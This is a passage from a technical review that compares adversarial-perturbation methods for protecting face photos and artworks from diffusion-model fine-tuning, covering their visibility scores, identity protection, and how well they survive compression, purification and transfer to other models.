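| With both (VCPro) | 35.3 dB | 2.06 | 0.21 |
| VCPro, changing only pixels in the region | 36.6 dB | 2.68 | 0.31 |

Marking the region raises PSNR by only 0.5 dB and mainly shifts the damage in generated images from the background to the face. The penalty on coarse changes accounts for most of the gain in PSNR but weakens protection by both measures. Restricting the changes to the marked region raises PSNR further, but it damages the generated faces less and, according to Mi and colleagues, makes the face in the protected photo look noisier.

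The penalty also reduces the perturbation overall. Mi and colleagues measured the perturbation's coarse and fine components with and without the penalty. With it, the coarse component fell by 61%, from 17.4 to 6.8, and the fine component fell by 39%, from 11.5 to 7.0. If the program had only moved the changes into finer patterns, the fine component would have grown.

VCPro's changes are still visible. Viewers preferred the clean photo to VCPro's version in 64% of comparisons on VGGFace2 and 77% on CelebA-HQ. The preference was stronger on CelebA-HQ even though the PSNR of the protected photos was 4 dB higher there, perhaps because flaws stand out more in sharp, well-lit portraits.

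### Changing the latent instead of the pixels

A protection method can also change the photo's latent, the compressed version that Stable Diffusion works with, and then decode the result. The decoder is trained to produce realistic pictures, so a change to the latent may appear as slightly different skin texture instead of grain. Yang and colleagues describe one such method, Latent Diffusion Unlearning (2025), which alternates between removing noise and reversing that process. They say it makes protected photos look better, but they do not include it in their comparison.

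PSNR and similar scores may be poor measures of this kind of change. A slightly shifted eyebrow can lower PSNR a lot and still look natural. The shift may also matter more to the photo's owner than faint grain, because it changes how the person looks. Researchers testing these methods should therefore ask viewers both whether the photo looks altered and whether it still looks like the person.

### Changing one pixel in twenty

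SEAL, the method by Yang and colleagues, changes only 5% of a photo's pixels (13,107 at 512 by 512), each by up to about 13 levels. Changing so few pixels can still affect the whole latent. Stable Diffusion's latent has 64 by 64 positions, each corresponding to a block of 8 by 8 pixels. If SEAL's changed pixels were spread evenly, every block would contain about three. This may explain why SEAL succeeds while Ahn and colleagues failed when they perturbed only the central or facial area of artworks. Limiting the perturbation to those areas lowered FID from 299 to 260, and they concluded that the model could still learn the style from the untouched areas. SEAL leaves no large area untouched, and it protects faces rather than styles.

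SEAL targets the image encoder, which outputs a mean and a variance for each number in the latent. During training, each number is sampled from the distribution with that mean and variance. SEAL chooses the perturbation that maximizes the sum of the variances. This makes the sampled latents noisier, so the model being fine-tuned gets a less consistent picture of the face.

The program searches for the best pixels and the best changes together:

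1. Give every pixel a score, random at first, and select the 13,107 pixels with the highest scores.
2. Apply the current changes to those pixels, encode the photo and compute the total variance.
3. Use the gradient to adjust the changes, and clip them to the limit.
4. Raise or lower the pixels' scores according to how much each change contributes to the variance, then select again.

After 300 rounds, the program keeps the best version it found. Selecting the top scores is all-or-nothing and has no useful gradient, so step 4 uses the gradient of a smooth function of the scores instead.

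On its own, this search concentrates the dots around the eyes and nose, where people look most, so Yang and colleagues add a penalty for dense clusters. Face-analysis software labels the parts of the photo, and each part gets a weight of 1.0 for eyes, 0.9 for the nose and mouth, 0.8 for skin, 0.02 for hair and 0 for the background. The program multiplies the share of changed pixels in each 7-by-7-pixel window by the weight and penalizes any result above 0.15.

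At the average density, a window contains two or three dots. The penalty begins at about eight dots per window on an eye and ten on skin, and never applies in hair, so it allows several times the average density on the face and prevents only the densest clusters.

Yang and colleagues compared SEAL with other methods on 50 people from each of two face collections, VGGFace2 and CelebA-HQ, using DreamBooth on Stable Diffusion 2.1. Each cell below gives the results in that order. The portrait prompt is "a dslr portrait of sks person".

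| Method | PSNR | LPIPS | ISM, training prompt | ISM, portrait prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | – | – | 0.67 / 0.71 | 0.49 / 0.47 |
| SEAL | 41.1 / 41.0 dB | 0.07 / 0.06 | 0.11 / 0.08 | 0.15 / 0.10 |
| Anti-DreamBooth | 34.5 / 34.3 dB | 0.21 / 0.20 | 0.35 / 0.35 | 0.27 / 0.24 |
| VCPro | 36.4 / 37.4 dB | 0.16 / 0.13 | 0.59 / 0.59 | 0.44 / 0.42 |
| MYOPIA | 34.4 / 33.8 dB | 0.11 / 0.13 | 0.55 / 0.51 | 0.51 / 0.49 |

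SEAL has the least visible changes and the strongest protection in the table. Its SSIM is 0.97, compared with 0.90 to 0.92 for the others, and its ISM stays at or below 0.15 for all six prompts. With LoRA instead of DreamBooth, its ISM is 0.26. However, JPEG compression or slight blurring removes most of the protection.

The results for the portrait prompt are more informative. With the training prompt, the detector found no face in 93% of SEAL's generated images, so ISM is based on few faces. ISM may also count people without any detected face as zero, since one test with a face detection failure rate of 100% has an ISM of 0.00. With the portrait prompt, the detector found a face in about two thirds of the images, and those faces still hardly resembled the person.

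In a smaller test with ten people from CelebA-HQ, Yang and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time. When the pixels to change were chosen at random, ISM rose from 0.07 to 0.68, close to the unprotected level, while LPIPS stayed low at 0.05. Changing few pixels keeps the photo clean by these scores, but the protection depends on which pixels are changed. It also depends on the objective, since ISM was 0.25 and 0.37 with two other ways of disturbing the variance.

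The cluster penalty slightly weakens the protection, raising ISM from 0.02 to 0.07. Removing the penalty hardly changed LPIPS for the whole photo but raised LPIPS within the face from 0.03 to 0.05.

### Why sparse changes score well on PSNR

PSNR depends on the squared change averaged over all pixels, so untouched pixels raise the score. Suppose a method changes a share $f$ of the pixels, and $s$ is the root mean square change among those pixels. The mean squared error for the photo is then $fs^2$, and

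$$\mathrm{PSNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{s^2}+10\log_{10}\frac{1}{f}$$

The first term is the PSNR of a photo in which every pixel changes this much. The second is the increase in PSNR from changing only some of the pixels, which is $10\log_{10}20$, or 13.0 dB, when 5% of them change. This increase does not depend on whether people find isolated dots harder to see.

SEAL has a higher PSNR than Anti-DreamBooth (41.1 dB compared with 34.5) because it leaves most pixels unchanged. The pixels it alters have a root mean square change of about 10 levels, compared with about 5 across the whole photo for Anti-DreamBooth. If SEAL changed every pixel by about 10 levels, its PSNR would be 28.1 dB. The larger changes lower its PSNR by about 6.5 dB relative to Anti-DreamBooth, but leaving most pixels unchanged raises it by 13.0 dB, for a net lead of about 6.5 dB.

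A change can be easy to see even when PSNR is high. In an extreme case, turning a single black pixel white in a photo of this size gives a PSNR of 54 dB, but the white dot can be easy to spot if it is in a dark pupil.

The next table shows how protection and damage change with the share of altered pixels in the ten-person test. The sparsity bonus comes from the formula above.

| Pixels changed | Sparsity bonus | LPIPS | No face detected | ISM |
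|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 17.0 dB | 0.02 | 16% | 0.62 |
| 3% | 15.2 dB | 0.04 | 61% | 0.33 |
| 4% | 14.0 dB | 0.05 | 73% | 0.28 |
| 5% | 13.0 dB | 0.07 | 97% | 0.07 |
| 8% | 11.0 dB | 0.10 | 85% | 0.08 |
| 10% | 10.0 dB | 0.12 | 100% | 0.00 |

Yang and colleagues describe a sudden transition between 4% and 5% and call 5% the critical amount. But ISM falls more between 2% and 3% than between 4% and 5%, and face detection fails less often at 8% than at 5%. With only ten people, it is uncertain exactly where any such threshold lies.

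### Are scattered dots harder to see?

SEAL's changes are probably hard to see at a normal viewing distance, because the eye blurs neighbouring pixels together. A dot that differs by 10 levels partly blends into the untouched pixels around it. If the dots are randomly lighter or darker, then from far enough away they look like ordinary grain with a strength of about 2 levels, less than half the strength of Anti-DreamBooth's changes.

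Up close, the dots may be easier to see than dense grain. Chou and Li's formula gives a visibility threshold of 3 levels in the midtones, and SEAL's dots are more than three times as strong, although the formula doesn't account for their small size. With one pixel in twenty changed, the dots are typically only four or five pixels apart, so they may look like a fine speckle on smooth skin.

Yang and colleagues call the protected photos nearly indistinguishable from the originals, but their evidence is software scores and their own example pictures. A viewer test could check this by comparing SEAL with a dense perturbation weakened until its PSNR is also 41 dB. PSNR is a fair way to compare the two kinds of change if people notice both equally often, but if they notice the dots more often, SEAL's lead in PSNR overstates how clean its photos look.

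The test should also include pairs of identical photos and show every photo both at normal size and enlarged. Adding a version of SEAL without the cluster penalty would show whether spreading the dots out makes a visible difference on the face.

Viewers would have to find SEAL's dots considerably more noticeable than PSNR and LPIPS both suggest before Anti-DreamBooth became the better choice. Le and colleagues tested Anti-DreamBooth on VGGFace2 with the same base model as SEAL and a similar training setup. At a budget of 0.03, its photos had a PSNR of 38.4 dB and an LPIPS of 0.12, both worse than SEAL's. Its ISM was also worse, at 0.38 compared with 0.11 for SEAL.

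### Conflicting results for MYOPIA and VCPro

In the comparison by Yang and colleagues, VCPro and MYOPIA have a lower LPIPS than Anti-DreamBooth but barely hide the person's identity, with ISM between 0.42 and 0.59. With the portrait prompt, faces generated from MYOPIA-protected photos match the person slightly better than faces generated from unprotected photos. MYOPIA's protected photos also have a slightly lower PSNR than Anti-DreamBooth's, so they aren't clearly cleaner.

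Wu and colleagues had found much better protection with MYOPIA. Both papers tested it with the portrait prompt, so their results can be compared. Each cell gives ISM without and with protection.

| Method and photos | Original test (2025) | Later test (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-DreamBooth, VGGFace2 | 0.47 → 0.28 | 0.49 → 0.27 |
| MYOPIA, VGGFace2 | 0.47 → 0.30 | 0.49 → 0.51 |
| Anti-DreamBooth, CelebA-HQ | 0.41 → 0.33 | 0.47 → 0.24 |
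| MYOPIA, CelebA-HQ | 0.41 → 0.32 | 0.47 → 0.49 |

On VGGFace2, the two papers report almost identical results for Anti-DreamBooth, so a general difference in fine-tuning is unlikely to explain the gap for MYOPIA. Both used Stable Diffusion 2.1, four photos per person and 1,000 DreamBooth steps. The groups may have run MYOPIA differently. Yang and colleagues list the same cap and step counts as the original, but they don't list the weight for the visibility map. Wu and colleagues found that lowering this weight by just 0.01 raised ISM from 0.30 to 0.39. The two groups may also have used photos of different people, which could affect MYOPIA more than Anti-DreamBooth.

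In the later test, MYOPIA raised BRISQUE on VGGFace2 from 8.6 to 54.3 with the portrait prompt, so the generated images looked much worse, though they still showed the right person.

The two papers measured VCPro's protection differently. Mi and colleagues used image quality and whether people thought the generated pictures were synthetic. With DreamBooth, participants judged 96% to 97% of the pictures from models trained on VCPro-protected photos to be synthetic. But the results don't include the same figure for models trained on clean photos, and a picture can look synthetic and still show a recognizable person. Mi and colleagues don't report ISM, so their results don't contradict the high ISM values in the later comparison.

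The choice of measure may not be the whole explanation, because VCPro also did little damage to image quality in the later test on VGGFace2, where BRISQUE rose only from 17.3 to 21.5 with the training prompt. Mi and colleagues computed and tested their perturbations on Stable Diffusion 1.4, whereas the later test fine-tuned version 2.1. The change of version alone probably doesn't explain the weak result, since they also tried their perturbations on 2.1 and got a lower LIQE than on 1.4 (1.70 versus 2.06).

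Weaker perturbations don't explain the later result either. On CelebA-HQ, VCPro changed the photos more in the later test than in the original one (a PSNR of 37.4 dB instead of 39.3), yet ISM was still 0.59. Another possible cause is the marked region, which Yang and colleagues don't describe. Measuring ISM with VCPro's original masks would show whether VCPro hides a person's identity or mainly spoils the generated pictures.

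## Does the protection survive ordinary processing and newer models?

In most of the tests described so far, the stranger trained on unprocessed files and used the same model as the defender or a closely related one. In practice, a website may compress or shrink a photo on upload, and the stranger may use a different model. Either can weaken the protection, while the owner's photo remains visibly altered.

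The owner can't easily correct this later. Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, point out that nobody can change the protection on a picture that someone else has already downloaded, and that old versions can survive in internet archives. Replacing the posted picture with the clean original would remove the visible damage but also give strangers an unprotected copy. Evaluations should therefore weigh the visible damage against the protection that remains when someone trains on the photo.

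### Compression, resizing and blur

JPEG compression saves space mainly by storing fine detail less precisely, and shrinking a photo averages neighbouring pixels. Both mostly alter detail that people hardly notice. Sun, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Protective Perturbations Really Protect Portrait Privacy under Real-world Image Transformations?*, argue that compression and shrinking disrupt protection because many perturbations lie in that same detail.

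Park and colleagues measured the loss of protection for ten people from CelebA-HQ. They processed the protected photos, trained a LoRA on them and computed FSS, which combines face detection and face similarity (lower means stronger protection). They processed unprotected photos the same way, because compression alone can change the result. For the resizing test, they halved the photos and then enlarged them to their original size. WebP is another compressed image format.

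| Method | No processing | JPEG | Resizing | WebP | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.406 | 0.420 | 0.415 | 0.437 | 0.400 |
| PhotoGuard | 0.172 | 0.408 | 0.404 | 0.453 | 0.416 |
| ACE | 0.224 | 0.404 | 0.386 | 0.440 | 0.365 |
| Anti-DreamBooth | 0.308 | 0.399 | 0.366 | 0.420 | 0.379 |
| CAAT | 0.334 | 0.387 | 0.418 | 0.434 | 0.415 |
| MetaCloak | 0.321 | 0.338 | 0.339 | 0.404 | 0.323 |
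| PDM, ordinary training | 0.100 | 0.209 | 0.292 | 0.362 | 0.240 |
| PDM, trained with processing | 0.070 | 0.123 | 0.176 | 0.221 | 0.165 |

PhotoGuard was the strongest existing method on unprocessed photos, but JPEG compression removed nearly all of its protection, raising its FSS from 42% of the unprotected score to 97%. MetaCloak kept almost all of its protection under JPEG, resizing and blur, probably because it applies random operations to the photos while computing the perturbation. But it gave little protection even on unprocessed photos. Its FSS was about 80% of the unprotected score both before and after these operations.

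PDM, Park and colleagues' own method, did best throughout. In the last stage of its training, the program compresses or resizes most of the protected images, or adds noise to them, before scoring them. In the table, a version trained without this step lost much more protection. The step also helped against WebP compression and blur, which were not part of the training, but WebP still tripled PDM's FSS, to half the score for unprotected photos.

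Paintings also lost protection after JPEG compression. Style similarity (CSD) rose from 0.252 to 0.445 for paintings protected with PhotoGuard and from 0.145 to 0.280 for those protected with PDM, compared with 0.398 for unprotected paintings. The test covered only ten artists, so PhotoGuard scoring above the unprotected paintings may be due to chance.

SEAL changes only one pixel in twenty and had the best visibility scores in its developers' comparison, but its protection is especially fragile. Yang and colleagues processed SEAL-protected VGGFace2 photos before DreamBooth training, then measured face similarity (ISM). Unprotected photos gave an ISM of 0.67 in their main test.

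| Processing of SEAL's photos | No face detected | ISM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 0.09 |
| JPEG, lightest compression tested | 3% | 0.66 |
| Blur, weakest tested | 8% | 0.67 |
| Halved in size and enlarged again | 8% | 0.67 |
| Slightly cropped and enlarged again | 7% | 0.64 |
| Random noise, weakest tested | 92% | 0.13 |
| Random noise, strongest tested | 3% | 0.66 |

Even a slight crop, like one for a profile picture, brought back nearly all of the likeness. SEAL's isolated dots differ sharply from the pixels around them, so blending neighbouring pixels is likely to weaken them. Cropping alone doesn't blend pixels, but enlarging the cropped photo does. SEAL's strong results therefore apply only to photos that are almost unchanged when someone fine-tunes a model on them.

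A photo may also go through several operations in a row, as when someone screenshots it and sends it through a messaging app. Sun and colleagues tested this by compressing 100 CelebA-HQ photos and then halving their size. Their tests cover AI editing and programs that animate a portrait to match recorded speech, not fine-tuning. They compared the output for each protected photo with the output for its clean version, so a higher PSNR means weaker protection.

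DF-RAP, a protection designed to withstand compression by social networks, failed under this combination, with PSNR rising from 12.9 to 27.4 dB. For animated portraits, PSNR rose from 18.4 to 21.8 dB with Mist and from 18.3 to 21.9 dB with PhotoGuard. Sun and colleagues conclude that pixel-level protections in general struggle with such sequences, but PSNR rose by less than 1 dB with FaceLock and FaceShield, two methods they tested that target editing by diffusion models. The main results don't include clean photos that went through the same processing, so they don't show how much of the remaining difference comes from the protection.

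### Purification with generative models

Someone who suspects that a photo is protected can purify it, for example by having an image generator redraw it. The generator replaces the fine detail with its own version, which removes most of the perturbation.

Park and colleagues tested two published purifications of this kind, and both removed most of every method's protection. After one, FSS was between 0.404 and 0.413 for all protection methods and 0.408 for unprotected photos. After the other, FSS was 0.373 with PDM and 0.389 without protection. Training PDM with compression and resizing made almost no difference here.

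Hönig and colleagues had reached a similar result for artistic style, using human judges. They protected pictures by five historical and five contemporary artists with Glaze, Mist or Anti-DreamBooth, at settings chosen for maximum protection. They then purified the pictures and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 18 pictures per artist. Workers on Mechanical Turk compared an image from this model with one from a model trained on the unprotected art, and chose the one that looked better or, in a separate test, the one that better matched the artist's style.

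If purification removed all the protection, workers would choose the image from the model fine-tuned on purified art 50% of the time. With the most effective purification, the median across artists was above 40% for each of the three tools. Some protection remained on average, but far too little to prevent imitation. The rates were nearly the same for historical artists (42.2%) and contemporary ones (43.5%), so the model's prior knowledge of famous styles doesn't explain the results.

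Hönig and colleagues also report that a forger who tries four approaches and keeps the best image for each prompt gets better results than the model trained on unprotected art. That comparison favours the forger, because the other model is allowed only one attempt. It reflects how a forger could work, but it doesn't show that the protection has no effect.

The workers weren't artists, who might notice differences in style that the workers missed. Hönig and colleagues say that most of the artists they approached were reluctant to join a study of the tools' limitations. They argue that non-artists' opinions matter anyway, since potential customers may judge a picture the same way.

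*Fragile by Design* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four protections for face photos, including Anti-DreamBooth and SimAC, against DreamBooth. It concludes that none remains effective after purification, even with simple smoothing filters that use no machine learning. With SimAC, for example, filtering raised ISM from 0.50 to 0.71, about the same as the 0.69 for clean photos.

For Anti-DreamBooth, this conclusion is too strong. With the prompt used in training, filtering raised ISM from 0.40 to 0.55, still below the clean value. With the prompt "a dslr portrait of sks person", the detector found no face in 30% of the images generated after filtering, compared with 13% for clean photos, and ISM was 0.31 instead of 0.44. When the two measures are combined, the images reached 57% of the clean score after filtering and about 90% after the generative purifications. These figures come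 from one person's photos and 30 generated images per prompt, though Chen and colleagues say that other people's photos gave consistent results.

### The replies

The Glaze team tested the strongest of Hönig and colleagues' purification methods and confirmed that it substantially weakened Glaze version 1 and had some effect on version 2.0. They then released version 2.1, which they describe as more resistant. They support this with example pictures but no measurements, and say the effect still varies considerably between styles and artists.

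Their main technical objection is that purification replaces some of the artist's own detail, and replaces more of it as it removes more of the perturbation. This loss should especially hurt imitations of textured styles. They later added that the researchers' own code produced better images than the version they had first tested, so the loss may be smaller than they had thought.

According to the team, protection is more vulnerable to purification on art with flat colours and little texture. Perturbations are also more visible on such art, so an illustrator who works in this style may end up with more visible damage and keep less of the protection than a painter.

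The two groups also disagree about whether imperfect protection is worth having. The Glaze team compares its tool to antivirus software and spam filters, which are useful even though attackers sometimes get past them. This comparison works for pictures an artist has yet to post, but less well for those already online, because an update can't reach the copies strangers have saved.

Hönig and colleagues warn that a false sense of security may lead artists to publish work they would otherwise have held back. This is narrower than the claim the team also attributes to them, that imperfect protection is worse than none. Artists who post only because they trust the tool risk more than those who would post anyway. For the second group, the tool takes some effort and reduces image quality somewhat, but it may stop less determined imitators.

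AntiPure tries to disrupt the purification itself. Its developers, Yang and colleagues (a different group from SEAL's), reasoned that if the purifying model makes mistakes, the fine-tuned model will learn from flawed pictures. The purifying model keeps the photo's overall structure, so the perturbation can only affect fine detail. The perturbation strengthens the fine detail that the purifying model predicts in each small patch. It also makes the model's noise predictions more alike across timesteps, so that the model is less able to judge what to remove.

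The next table shows results for DreamBooth on photos that had gone through thorough purification.

| Protection | ISM, CelebA-HQ | BRISQUE, CelebA-HQ | ISM, VGGFace2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AntiPure | 0.61 | 43.6 | 0.55 |
| Anti-DreamBooth | 0.64 | 31.8 | 0.59 |
| AdvDM | 0.66 | 31.3 | 0.59 |
| Mist | 0.67 | 37.0 | 0.59 |
| SimAC | 0.67 | 33.7 | 0.61 |

AntiPure did best, but the generated faces still closely resembled the person. On CelebA-HQ, clean photos without purification gave an ISM of 0.69, so AntiPure lowered the similarity by only about 12%. Its developers acknowledge that it may not hide a person's identity and say it is meant to make fakes easier to recognize. The high BRISQUE score, which means poor image quality, fits this aim. However, purification alone can also lower image quality, and the comparison has no results for purified clean photos.

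AntiPure's advantage also depends on how heavily the stranger purifies the photos. After light purification, Anti-DreamBooth protected better than AntiPure (ISM of 0.60 versus 0.64). AntiPure's developers also assumed access to the purifying model, but a real defender would have to guess which model the stranger uses.

*Anti Tamper Protection for Unauthorized Individual Image Generation* (2025) adds a second perturbation that purification damages, so that a check can reveal the tampering. This could help a company that screens the photos its customers upload for fine-tuning, but a stranger who trains a model at home has no reason to run the check.

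### When the stranger uses another model

Park and colleagues also tested whether perturbations computed on Stable Diffusion 1.5 protect against fine-tuning of two other models. The table gives each model's FSS for the same ten people as a percentage of its score with unprotected photos, so 100% means the perturbation had no effect.

| Method | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | SDXL |
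|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard | 42% | 42% | 104% |
| ACE | 55% | 69% | 106% |
| Anti-DreamBooth | 76% | 74% | 105% |
| AdvDM | 84% | 81% | 105% |
| CAAT | 82% | 80% | 103% |
| PDM | 17% | 17% | 70% |

Protection carried over well to Stable Diffusion 2.1, whose image encoder is very similar to that of version 1.5. On SDXL, a larger model from 2023, none of the existing methods did better than no protection. PDM still had some effect, but far less than on the two older models.

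SDXL's image encoder, text encoders and denoiser are all different, so the test doesn't show which change matters most. For SDXL, the fine-tuning program also enlarged the photos from 512 to 1,024 pixels per side, which makes the perturbation's pattern coarser, and trained for 500 steps instead of 300.

Yang and colleagues computed SEAL's perturbation on Stable Diffusion 2.1 and also tested it on SDXL. The detector found no face in 69% of the images SDXL generated, but the others had an ISM of 0.56, compared with 0.07 on version 2.1. They say that none of the models they tested faithfully reproduced the person. That seems doubtful for SDXL, since unprotected photos reached an ISM of 0.71 on version 2.1 in their main test.

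Even with the same base model, a different training program can weaken the protection. When Hönig and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on art protected with Glaze, using a widely available script and no purification, raters preferred 30% of the resulting images to those from unprotected art. They calculate that Glaze's original evaluation implied at most 10% and attribute the gap to small differences in the fine-tuning setup.

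Many newer generators, such as FLUX, use a transformer as their denoiser instead of the convolutional network in Stable Diffusion and SDXL. Park and colleagues and SEAL's developers tested transfer only as far as SDXL. Park and colleagues used FLUX only to purify photos, and they leave open whether training PDM on several kinds of generator would make its protection carry over to newer ones. The failures on SDXL give little reason to expect that perturbations computed on Stable Diffusion 1.5 will work on models that differ even more from it.

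Some personalization tools need no fine-tuning. IP-Adapter FaceID, for example, extracts a description of the face with a recognition network and passes it to a generator already trained to use such descriptions. The photo never goes through the image encoder that SEAL and PhotoGuard target. SEAL's developers state that neither their method nor other protections aimed at the image encoder affect this kind of tool. A perturbation against such a tool would have to disturb the recognition network. An owner who wanted both kinds of protection would have to fit them into one perturbation budget or accept more visible damage.

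### Does resistance require a more visible perturbation?

A more robust perturbation will probably be more visible. Compression discards detail that people are unlikely to notice, so surviving it may require coarser patterns or larger changes. A comparison of two versions of SEAL doesn't test this, although SEAL's developers describe their results as evidence of a general trade-off between invisibility and robustness. The two versions had almost the same LPIPS, and both failed under JPEG, blur and resizing.

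Park and colleagues' results show that a visible perturbation doesn't necessarily survive processing. PhotoGuard's perturbation was nearly as visible on faces as those of MetaCloak and PDM, as measured by LPIPS, but compression removed almost all of its protection. Training PDM with processed images made it more resistant without a larger perturbation budget.

That training may still have made the perturbation more visible within the same budget. We can't tell, because Park and colleagues don't report PSNR or LPIPS for the version without it. They also ran the processing tests only at full strength. Running them on the scaled-down PDM would show how much resistance remains when the perturbation is less visible.

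AntiPure gained its small advantage without a clear increase in visible damage. At the same budget, its LPIPS on CelebA-HQ was 0.139, compared with 0.202 for Anti-DreamBooth. These values use the AlexNet version of LPIPS; with the VGG version, Mist scored slightly lower than AntiPure on CelebA-HQ. According to the AntiPure paper, the method creates a uniform grid pattern, which people might notice on smooth skin even if LPIPS is low.

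HF-ADB, one of the four methods that Chen and colleagues tested, concentrates stronger changes in fine detail, and its noise tended to persist after purification. But it gave little protection even before purification, when ISM was 0.65, close to the 0.69 for clean photos.

Even a clearly visible perturbation seems to help little against strong purification. Kang and colleagues tested budgets up to 18/255 and report that, after such purification, no combination of method and budget protected many of their artworks well enough to pass the threshold. Xu and colleagues' volunteers spotted most of the altered face photos at a lower budget.

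A visible pattern can make purification more likely. Chen and colleagues note that stripes and similar artefacts can show a stranger that someone has altered the photo. An invisible perturbation wouldn't remove this risk entirely, because the stranger may also suspect protection when fine-tuning fails.
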